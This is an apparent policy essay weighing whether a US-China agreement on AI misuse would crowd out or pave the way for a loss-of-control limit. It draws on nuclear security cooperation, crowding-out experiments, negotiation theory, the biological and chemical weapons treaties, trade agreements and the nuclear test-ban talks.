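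But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals first. They agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and signed START I five months before the Nunn-Lugar law. Much of the law's funding helped the former Soviet states make the cuts that START I required. Contacts between scientists developed in the same order. Americans and Soviets who had measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, to test ways of verifying a limit on nuclear tests, later helped set up joint work on guarding nuclear material. In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng describes a similar order in the wider nuclear system, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly about states and decades of practice under it produced controls that also kept weapons from non-state actors.

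The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism resembles the AI proposals more closely. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced it in July 2006. Members voluntarily endorsed a set of principles and held exercises in detecting smuggled material, tracing its origin and responding to an attack. The United States and Russia co-chaired the initiative, which included China from early on and grew to 89 countries. It spread skills and contacts widely, though nobody can tell whether it prevented an attack. The founding statement excluded the military nuclear programmes of the recognised nuclear powers.

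The two countries later signed further limits: START II in 1993 (which never took effect), a short treaty on deployed warheads in 2002, and New START in 2010. Some of these could support the stepping-stone view, since joint work probably made it easier for officials on both sides to deal with each other. But the treaties continued a series that had begun before either programme. New START came when it did mainly because START I expired in December 2009 and a new American president wanted better relations with Moscow.

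When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, it had kept most of its promises on nuclear security for two decades. That record had given Washington little basis for predicting the annexation, because a Russia bent on expansion would also have wanted to keep nuclear material away from Chechen militants. Russia was less cooperative where the work touched its core secrets, and it did not let American teams into the plants where it assembled warheads. Those refusals were probably better evidence of the partnership's limits than Russia's cooperation elsewhere.

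The joint work inside Russia suffered most after 2014. Moscow had already let the programme's original legal agreement lapse in 2013 and accepted a narrower one. By the end of 2014 Washington had suspended many scientific exchanges, and Moscow told American officials that it would stop most of the remaining security work at its nuclear sites. Some cooperation continued in other countries. Russia took back highly enriched uranium from Poland in 2016, although it stayed away from that year's Nuclear Security Summit. The Global Initiative kept its two co-chairs and held full meetings in 2015, 2017 and 2019. New START's inspections also continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, so the limit on arsenals survived the crisis about as well as the counterterrorism initiative did.

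Neither the Global Initiative nor New START came through the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 intact. The Global Initiative's official meetings stopped. Russia suspended its participation in New START a year later, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation, it said it would still notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Such notices take little effort, reveal no secrets and protect both sides from a fatal misunderstanding. The US-China incident channel has the same advantages, at least for accidents that a government is willing to admit, and might outlast a crisis that ended joint work inside laboratories.

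## Whether a small agreement uses up attention and negotiating effort

On the substitute view, a misuse agreement uses up diplomatic capital that governments could otherwise have put toward a loss-of-control limit. That capital includes leaders' time, expert work, concessions and domestic support. Not all of these run down with use, and some can grow.

### Which parts run down

When two presidents spend an hour on terrorists, they have an hour less for everything else. AI came near the bottom of China's list of results from September, even though Trump and Xi had four meetings planned that year. But what leaders learn can carry over. A president who has already heard how a model could help a terrorist needs less explanation when the next briefing is about a model that broke out of a test environment.

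Few officials understand the models and recruiting more takes months, so expert time is fixed in the short run, though it can expand over several years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body, has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society writes that these arrangements have strengthened the case for giving CAISI much more money, and hopes that the talks with China will push both governments to build the institutions they lack. So work on misuse could leave fewer experts available for loss of control in 2027 but more in 2029.

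A government can't offer the same concession twice, but misuse agreements of the kind under discussion require few. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an exchange without bargaining, which would require none. A government might still lose leverage, though not negotiating effort, if it can no longer trade its cooperation on misuse for something on loss of control.

Domestic support, which is part of diplomatic capital, might fall if voters and legislators think the problem is being handled, or rise if they see that an agreement with a rival can work. Researchers have run many experiments on this, mostly about climate policy.

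### Experiments on climate policy

In six experiments, behavioural scientists asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also adopt a *nudge*, a mild measure that changes what happens by default but leaves people free to opt out. This one enrolled households in a renewable-energy plan unless they declined. Participants offered the nudge could choose it along with the tax.

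| Test | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge also on offer | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the same test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax described as raising prices | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Further test of the costly tax | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, with an unrelated nudge on retirement saving | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Question about the nudge before or after the tax | 409 | 61% | 43% |
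| The same, among graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. Pooled across all the environmental tests, the nudge lowered support for the tax by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. In the test that checked the reverse order, considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86 percent.

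The researchers concluded that a cheap measure gives people false hope of solving a problem without much cost. In the last experiment, they told some participants that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly. Of these participants, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who had considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

Seth Werfel found a similar effect in Japan, where the government had encouraged people to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, Werfel asked about 12,000 people whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also received a checklist to mark what they did to save energy, and they were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax. A checklist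 with one very easy action made no difference. In the abstract of *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel adds that the effect was larger among people who had done more, and that it may have arisen partly because people came to see energy and the environment as less important issues.

Later tests found weaker effects. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave American participants a similar checklist. In their first study, of 3,182 people, the checklist lowered support for a carbon tax by 0.16 standard deviations when the description of the tax stressed the cost to households, but had no significant effect when it stressed the cost to industry. In their second, of 1,599 people, 45 percent of those with the checklist supported the tax, compared with 50 percent of those without it, a difference that could have been chance. Combining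 the two studies gave an effect of 0.12. When participants also wrote about how their actions reflected their values, support rose to 57 percent.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties, in which reading about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in agriculture. But when other researchers pooled 38 studies of environmental spillover with 26,613 participants in total, they found strong evidence that encouraging one green behaviour has no effect on others. Their analysis covered people's own behaviour and intentions, so it bears only indirectly on support for government policy.

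A small step probably does reduce support for a stronger policy, but only slightly. The effect is most likely when the stronger policy looks costly to the respondent and the small step looks like progress on the same problem. Governments could easily see a misuse agreement and a compute cap this way, since both concern catastrophic harm from AI and only the cap is expensive.

An experiment on business regulation is a closer match. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports that voters, activists and government officials became less keen on strict environmental rules after learning that companies had adopted modest voluntary ones. Malhotra (2019) gives the example of a ban on plastic food packaging. The voluntary alternative could be deep (70 percent recycled content) or shallow (30 percent), and either all companies or only half could take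 part.

The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much each one did. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of strict rules won in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all companies adopted the shallow measure, and 4 percent when all adopted the deep one. A misuse agreement between the two leading AI powers would also be broad and shallow. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were regulating the same packaging that the ban covered, whereas a misuse agreement would not limit frontier development.

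### Experiments and polls on AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main experiments on whether concern about one AI danger displaces concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi ran all three in 2024, one with 3,000 Americans, one with 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain, and one with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about either existential risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

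Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. Participants in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significant after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no such fall in the third.

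The substitute view predicts that action on the more familiar danger will reduce concern about loss of control, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the opposite direction. They also used news items, which raise alarm, whereas a signed agreement may lower it. Their results show that people can worry about two AI dangers at once, which makes it less plausible that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such results leave open whether warnings about the future distract institutions, which have to divide funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

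There appears to be no published experiment in which people learn about a misuse agreement and then give their views on limits on AI development. The nearest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

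Support for the ban fell 42 points once a milder option was offered, but the poll cannot show strong crowding out because respondents had to pick one option, whereas participants in the nudge experiments could pick both. The milder option also went well beyond misuse, since it included safeguards to stop AI from evading human control.

### From survey answers to governments

Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices, usually within minutes of reading about the alternative, whereas governments work on a treaty for years while companies and allies lobby them. The behavioural scientists who tested the nudge acknowledged that the legislative process might limit its effect on policy. But policy experience does not seem to prevent the effect. More than half of the public policy graduates had held jobs that involved policy, and the nudge also lowered support for the tax among those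 who had.

Surveys may also measure the wrong thing. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish supporting a climate policy from giving it priority, because governments have limited budgets, time and capacity. A minister can support a compute cap and never schedule a meeting about it. If a misuse agreement mainly lowers the priority of loss of control, a question about support would miss most of the effect. The fall in perceived importance that Werfel suspected is the closest these experiments come to measuring a change in priority.

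Public support for limits on AI is high enough to survive some crowding out. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, but even a fall as large as the biggest in the nudge experiments would leave a clear majority. The US government has not set a limit despite this support, so a lack of public support is probably not the main obstacle. A smaller loss of support could still matter in a close vote, since the US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty.

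*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk, and no difference by political ideology. A misuse agreement could therefore raise domestic support for regulation if governments publicised the danger to justify the agreement.

### Resolution 1540 and the Nuclear Security Summits

Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists offer a test on real governments. In early 2004 the world learned the extent of the network that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had used to sell nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. On 28 April that year the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts, and to control the relevant materials. It gave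 governments six months to report on what they had done. A committee with a small group of experts tracks how states carry out the resolution, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

President Barack Obama brought the subject to heads of government. Forty-seven countries attended the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments made voluntary pledges, and over those years about a dozen countries gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium.

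The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, has long argued that the surest way to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists is to abolish them. When the Council debated the draft of Resolution 1540, several governments objected that it focused on terrorists and included almost nothing about disarmament, which the nuclear powers had promised to pursue under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council added a line about disarmament obligations to the preamble, which is not binding. Critics later made a similar complaint about the summits, which dealt almost entirely with civilian material even though military stocks held more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material.

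Disarmament did go badly in much of this period. Three months after Resolution 1540, the United States said that nobody could effectively verify a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, which undercut plans to negotiate one. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, produced no treaty. The 2005 and 2015 review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty both ended without agreement on substance. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed American and Russian strategic warheads by up to a third, but Russia did not accept.

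Defenders reply that other causes explain the stall, and the dates support them. Work on terrorism did not leave any of the governments involved short of diplomats. When the resolution passed, the Geneva conference had produced nothing for eight years, since the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and Russia abandoned START II in response. After 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on ending production of weapons material because a halt would have locked in India's larger stock. The 2015 conference broke down over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia's objections to further cuts included American missile defence.

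The first summit took place in the best year for disarmament in this period. Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START four days before the Washington meeting opened. The following month, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a 64-point plan that included disarmament. One White House coordinator, Gary Samore, was responsible for both arms control and nuclear terrorism. If attention had been the main constraint, the two efforts should have interfered with each other most in those weeks. But Obama cared about both, and his enthusiasm may have hidden considerable competition for time.

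Domestic support did run out in this case, but not because of the summits, which relied on voluntary pledges and used up little support in the Senate. To win the Senate's approval of New START, the administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty needed votes from many of the same senators, and Obama never brought it to a vote. Passing one limit on states' own weapons had probably made it harder to pass the next.

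Resolution 1540 took up officials' time, especially in small countries whose few diplomats had to write reports and draft export laws, but those countries had no arsenals to cut. The work also did not stop non-aligned governments from pursuing disarmament. They joined conferences on the human effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in 2017 they supplied most of the 122 votes for a treaty banning the weapons. The nuclear powers stayed away from those negotiations.

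The history gives little support to the claim that the anti-terrorism work crowded out disarmament by absorbing effort. It also gives little support to the stepping-stone view, since after more than twenty years the 1540 committee still has no role in reducing states' own arsenals.

### Staff for the US-China talks

In 2026, the US-China talks on AI depend on a few people with many other duties. Bessent runs the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to him. Treasury is not usually a leading agency on AI, and Asia Society expects Treasury's small staff to struggle to coordinate the other agencies that want to take part. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met Bessent in Manhattan in September, also oversees finance, domestic commerce and monetary policy. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi,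 Xi's chief of staff. Cai has more authority over security agencies than He Lifeng, but also a heavier workload.

Judging by the Miami agenda, trade is the main other demand on these officials' time. If Bessent and He dropped the talks on misuse, they would probably spend most of that time on trade. A misuse agreement therefore takes little senior time away from loss of control, because neither government has given that subject much.

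The competition for technical staff's time is more direct. Any serious exchange with China would need CAISI's testers, and a tester who spends a month comparing cyberattack tests with Chinese colleagues cannot spend that month designing a test for whether a model hides its actions. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration carried out that month's executive order on AI.

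How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse. The US Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. An agreement on nuclear misuse could rely on those specialists and leave CAISI mostly free. An agreement on cyberattacks would draw on the same people who would investigate a model that broke into a company's network by itself.

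China has a similar shortage, since its few institutions able to test advanced models would probably have to work on both subjects. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Asia Society thinks this would make the academy's participation awkward.

Separate talks could make the shortage of specialists worse. MacCarthy and Schonander want any international cooperation on regulating AI to proceed separately from the technical dialogue. This would keep disputes over limits from damaging the work on misuse, but it would also require a second team drawn from the same few specialists.

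## How settling the easy issue first changes bargaining over the hard one

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping talks on misuse apart from talks on limits. Doing so would also rule out *issue linkage*, which is negotiating two matters as one package so that a gain on one makes up for a concession on the other.

In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. He calls the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal a zone of possible agreement, and finds that adding an issue can create or widen this zone because each side gives way on what it cares about less. Adding an issue can also let the stronger side extract a one-sided gain, or destroy an existing zone. Removing an issue can have any of the same effects. He adds that larger packages are more complicated and take more information and effort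 to negotiate, which may cancel the advantage of adding issues.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They measure how much better or worse off each state would be than with no agreement.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse agreement | 3 | 5 |
| Development limit | 4 | −3 |
| Both as one package | 7 | 2 |

State A wants a limit on loss of control. State B expects to lose by it, perhaps because it is behind and hopes to catch up. If they negotiate the limit and a misuse agreement as a package, both gain and both sign. If they take the issues separately, they sign the misuse agreement, and then B refuses the limit because the limit alone would leave it worse off.

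A prefers the package, which gives it 7 instead of 3, while B prefers to split the issues, which gives it 5 instead of 2. B therefore has a reason to propose starting with the easy issue even if it never intends to discuss the hard one, and A can't tell from the proposal alone whether B is being practical or evasive.

The two states can still agree on the limit if they negotiate it separately, because A can pay B to accept it. The limit is worth 4 to A and B loses 3 from it, so any payment between 3 and 4 leaves both better off. With a payment of 3.5, A ends up with 3.5 in total and B with 5.5. The states adopt the same two agreements as in the package, but A has to find a new concession to get B to accept the limit, because it can no longer offer the misuse agreement in exchange.

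A may have no suitable concession to offer, though. B has to value the concession nearly as much as A minds making it. If A loses 1.5 for every unit B gains, A would lose 4.5 by compensating B for the limit, which is more than the limit is worth to A. Looser controls on chip exports, which Washington kept out of the September talks, may have this problem, because chips that help Beijing also reduce the American lead and would make a compute cap harder to enforce.

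Linkage can also backfire. If the misuse agreement were worth only 2 to B, the package would leave B worse off by 1, so B would reject it. If A insisted on the package, they would lose a misuse agreement that both wanted.

The example also depends on one state wanting the limit, and in 2026 neither government publicly did. If a limit left A worse off by 1 and B by 3, the package would be worth 2 to each. Both would accept it over no agreement, but both would prefer the misuse agreement alone, so neither would insist on linking the two. Signing a misuse agreement would then give up leverage that neither state was going to use. That loss would matter only if another incident like those of July persuaded one government to want a limit after it had signed.

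### Whether a government would hold the easy agreement back

Linkage works only if B believes that A would refuse a misuse agreement that benefits A. If B rejects the package, A has to choose between signing the misuse agreement alone, which is worth 3 to A, and carrying out its threat, which is worth nothing to either side. B knows this. B gets 2 by accepting the package and 5 if A gives in, so, leaving aside the cost of delay, B should accept only if it thinks the chance of A giving in is below 40 percent.

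A could make the threat more believable by restricting its own choices. Its leader could publicly promise not to sign a partial agreement, or its legislature could refuse to fund cooperation on misuse unless the agreement also limits loss of control. Both steps are risky because they would still bind A if it had misjudged B.

If failure means no agreement at all, holding out is better for A than signing the misuse agreement at once only if the chance of success is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Suppose instead that A can give up after a year and sign the misuse agreement then, and that the delay leaves A worse off by 1 whether or not holding out succeeds. The chance then needs to be above only 25 percent. But the chance is also lower in that case, because a rival that expects A to give up has less reason to concede.

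Delay would also leave hospitals, banks and their customers exposed to attack while their government used their protection as a bargaining chip. If terrorists attacked with an AI model in the meantime, the leader who had refused to cooperate against them would find it very hard to defend the decision. I suspect most leaders would anticipate this and sign, so the leverage would be much smaller than the figures in the example.

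Governments could instead sign the easy agreement now and attach a promise to negotiate the hard issue later. The state that wants the limit then has to trust the other to keep that promise. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* explains that whoever moves first in an exchange risks exploitation. The longest test of such a promise began with a British proposal about germ warfare.

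### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using poison gas and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Diplomats usually treated the two together until 10 July 1969, when Britain gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a draft treaty to eliminate only biological weapons. In September the Soviet Union and its allies answered with a draft covering both.

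The Soviet representative argued that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Other critics thought it would weaken the pressure for a chemical ban. The United States backed Britain in supporting a separate treaty. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and Washington argued that they would not give them up without reliable proof that everyone else had done so. It said biological weapons posed less difficult problems, so a ban on them should not have to wait.

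On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons. He asked for nothing in return. After that, the United States could no longer offer to give up biological weapons in exchange for concessions, because it had already renounced them.

In August 1970 twelve countries, including India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden, urged the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament to keep dealing with chemical and biological weapons together. Two days later the American delegate, James Leonard, responded at length to the case for linking them (*Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting*, 1970). The UN General Assembly later commended the twelve countries' approach.

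Some argued that all weapons of mass destruction should be dealt with together. Leonard replied that a biological ban would then have to wait for nuclear disarmament as well. He also answered the warning about a chemical arms race. Biological weapons act too slowly to be much use in retaliation, he said, while chemical weapons act at once, so a state that gave up biological weapons would have no reason to build more chemical ones. He added that the United States had made no lethal chemical weapons since Nixon's announcement.

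Leonard's main point was that, under the Soviet draft, the United States would have had no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union had destroyed all of its nerve agent or only a fraction, because photographs could not show how much a country had produced. He could not say how long a chemical treaty would take. He recalled that governments had first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1950s and had agreed on only a partial one by 1963.

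On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone, calling it a possible first step towards eliminating both chemical and biological weapons. Michael Guhin reported the change the same day in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*. The Soviet ambassador had hinted earlier that Moscow could move once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Guhin thought the Soviets now expected this fairly soon. If so, they had made their concession first and relied on Washington to ratify afterwards. A US Senate dispute over tear gas and herbicides held up both the Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, and President Gerald Ford ratified them only in January 1975, almost four years after the Soviet concession.

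The United States gave up little by accepting the biological treaty. Kissinger (1971) wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that on-site inspection would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive" to work, and that the weapons had "questionable utility". Every agency therefore accepted a treaty that relied on complaints to the UN Security Council. Kissinger also saw an advantage in binding other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone.

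Mexico still preferred one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), its delegation suggested that states renounce biological weapons one by one, as Nixon had, while they negotiated the joint ban. That would have produced most of the benefit of a biological treaty while keeping the treaty available as leverage in the chemical negotiations. When this suggestion failed, Mexico proposed a freeze on the most toxic chemical agents until a full treaty was ready, but the final text did not include it.

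Eleven countries asked for a stronger commitment to further talks, and the final text partly met their request. In Article IX, each party accepts the goal of prohibiting chemical weapons and undertakes "to continue negotiations in good faith" towards early agreement. Article XII calls for a conference after five years to review the treaty, including progress on chemical weapons. The promise worried the American military. According to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a memorandum in September 1971 that dealt mostly with the chemical weapons obligations the treaty might create.

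The General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, and its representative objected to disarmament limited to weapons "the use of which is unlikely in any case". China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the treaty a sham because it did not ban chemical weapons.

### Whether the separation delayed the chemical ban

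The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Almost 21 years later, in January 1993, 125 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris, according to *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Perry Robinson and Meselson, 1993). Talks moved slowly in between. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted very little progress in the mid-1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to work on a joint proposal and negotiated from 1976 to 1980 without finishing one. In March 1980 the Geneva committee set up a working group on chemical weapons, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

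The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written to oppose that treaty, blames the separation for putting the chemical talks "on the back burner for well over a decade". The dates fit, but they would also fit if the chemical talks had been hard from the start, which seems more likely to me. The main obstacle was the one Leonard had described before the separation. Each side wanted proof that the other had destroyed its stocks, and Moscow refused inspections intrusive enough to provide it. Moscow accepted them in 1987, under Gorbachev. By then Iraq had used gas repeatedly against Iran, and the United States was about to resume making chemical weapons after an 18-year pause. The biological treaty had little to do with any of these changes.

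Linkage is also unlikely to have given its supporters much leverage. The United States was in the position of B in the worked example, since it would not accept a chemical ban without proof. But it had already given up biological weapons and thought them of little military use, so the biological treaty was worth much less to it than the 5 in the example. A package that combined this small gain with the large loss from a chemical ban would have failed. The twelve countries that wanted to link the two bans had little else to offer, and holding firm would probably have produced no treaty on either.

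Article IX may have helped a little. It gave governments that wanted a chemical ban a legal promise to cite and regular conferences at which to cite it. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* that the Chemical Weapons Convention refers to the promise in its preamble. But the chemical ban took another 21 years, and there is no record of a government conceding a point because of Article IX. Separating the two bans probably brought the biological one forward by many years and made little difference to the date of the chemical one.

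The quick agreement on biological weapons left that treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, took advantage of this to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. The chemical treaty, by contrast, has an international inspectorate. Members of the biological treaty later tried and failed to negotiate binding checks, and Tuzmukhamedov notes that the treaty still has no system for monitoring compliance. A misuse agreement that governments sign quickly because nobody insists on checks could also stay without them, which would leave negotiators of a later loss-of-control limit with fewer checks to borrow.

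Settling the easy issue separately will probably work less well for AI than it did in the weapons precedent. Both treaties restricted states' own weapons, whereas a misuse agreement restricts outsiders. A dozen governments also raised the chemical ban in a standing committee year after year. The US-China dialogue has only two members, so no third government can use it to remind them of an unfinished promise.

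### Evidence from trade agreements

Economists have studied a similar question with much more data. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally charge all other members the same tariff on a product, but they may sign preferential agreements that lower tariffs only for chosen partners. Since the early 1990s, economists have debated whether these partial deals help bring about wider tariff cuts ("building blocks") or hinder them ("stumbling blocks").

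Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, found that the United States' preferential agreements held back its general tariff cuts. In the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade negotiation that ended in 1994, the United States cut its general tariffs less on products it imported from preferential partners than on similar products it did not import from them. Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found that several of the European Union's agreements had a similar effect over two rounds of negotiation, except where the partner went on to join the Union.

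Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?*, found the opposite in Latin America. They compared tariffs industry by industry in ten countries from 1990 to 2001. When a country lowered an industry's tariff for a partner, it tended to lower that tariff for everyone else too, and by more if the partner was an important supplier. This did not happen in customs unions, whose members set their outside tariffs together. But the three economists reported in a VoxEU article that neither customs unions nor the other agreements made countries more protectionist towards outsiders.

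The disagreement partly reflects different settings. The American and European tariffs came out of a worldwide negotiation, where countries trade cuts for concessions. The Latin American countries were largely free to lower their tariffs alone. A country that exempts one supplier while taxing the rest may end up buying from a more expensive source and losing the tariff revenue, which gave them a reason to lower the general tariff too.

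Limão's explanation for the stumbling block is closer to the AI case. In the model in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (2006), a large country gives partners lower tariffs in return for cooperation on something else, such as labour standards or intellectual property. The lower tariffs are valuable to partners only while other countries pay more. A general tariff cut would reduce that advantage and weaken the threat of withdrawing it, so the large country keeps its general tariffs higher than it otherwise would.

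A misuse agreement could create the same problem if one side rewarded the other's cooperation with a privilege. If Washington exempted China from some chip controls in return for help against terrorists, it would have a reason to keep the remaining controls, since they make the exemption worth having, and would be less willing to trade them for a limit on development. Without such a reward, this incentive mostly disappears. Keeping a dangerous model from a terrorist group is worth about as much to both governments whether or not they also agree to slow down, so a misuse agreement alone gives neither a reason to prevent a limit.

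## How a misuse agreement can be presented as having dealt with catastrophic risk

A misuse agreement could make a loss-of-control limit less likely even if it gives neither government a reason to prevent one. Governments sometimes accept limits because voters, scientists and campaigners demand them. If those people come to believe that the misuse agreement has dealt with the dangers of AI, they may stop demanding further limits.

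### How reassurance would work

1. Two governments sign an agreement against terrorists and criminals and give it a broad name, such as a deal on "AI safety" or "super intelligence".
2. Most people hear the name but never learn what the agreement leaves out.
3. People who feared an AI catastrophe of any kind worry less, and campaigns for limits lose members and press coverage.
4. Leaders have already received credit for acting, so they see little to gain from a limit that would cost them more.

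Each step depends on a condition that may not hold. A broad name misleads only people who hear about the agreement and take the name literally. The gap stays hidden only if journalists don't explain it and no accident like the one at Hugging Face exposes it. Campaigns shrink only if the agreement seems to settle their supporters' main worry, and it gives no reassurance to someone who fears losing a job to AI. Leaders lose a reason to go further only if public pressure was influencing them.

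Some invented numbers show how much that last condition matters. Suppose the chance of a limit without a misuse agreement is 10 percent, half of that chance depends on public pressure, and the agreement removes three quarters of the pressure. The agreement then lowers the chance of a limit by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.75, or almost four percentage points. If only a tenth of the chance depends on public pressure, the agreement lowers it by less than one point.

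The experiments on crowding out recorded people's answers within minutes, while the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers evidence over decades. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Unlike a misuse agreement, it restricted the signatories' own weapons, but it also reduced the harm that most alarmed the public while the arms race behind it continued.

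### The failed talks on a complete test ban

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. By 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign that followed, led by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a ban on all tests. A year later, 77 percent of Americans wanted the pause to continue.

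Governments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Washington also wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, usually 20 times a year, a figure based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

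The American demand rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts announced that earthquakes were much harder to tell from explosions than the experts had thought. The analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and because the work was highly classified, nobody found the error for several years.

The two sides moved closer, as these figures from Burr and Montford and from Time's *world test ban chronology* show.

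| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Privately, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Randall Forsberg, who wrote the 1980 appeal that launched the nuclear freeze campaign, was struck by how small the gap was and wondered why the two sides had not settled on five.

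The Soviet Union probably objected to inspections themselves, not to their number. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. When the American and British negotiators reached Moscow in July 1963, he refused even one inspection.

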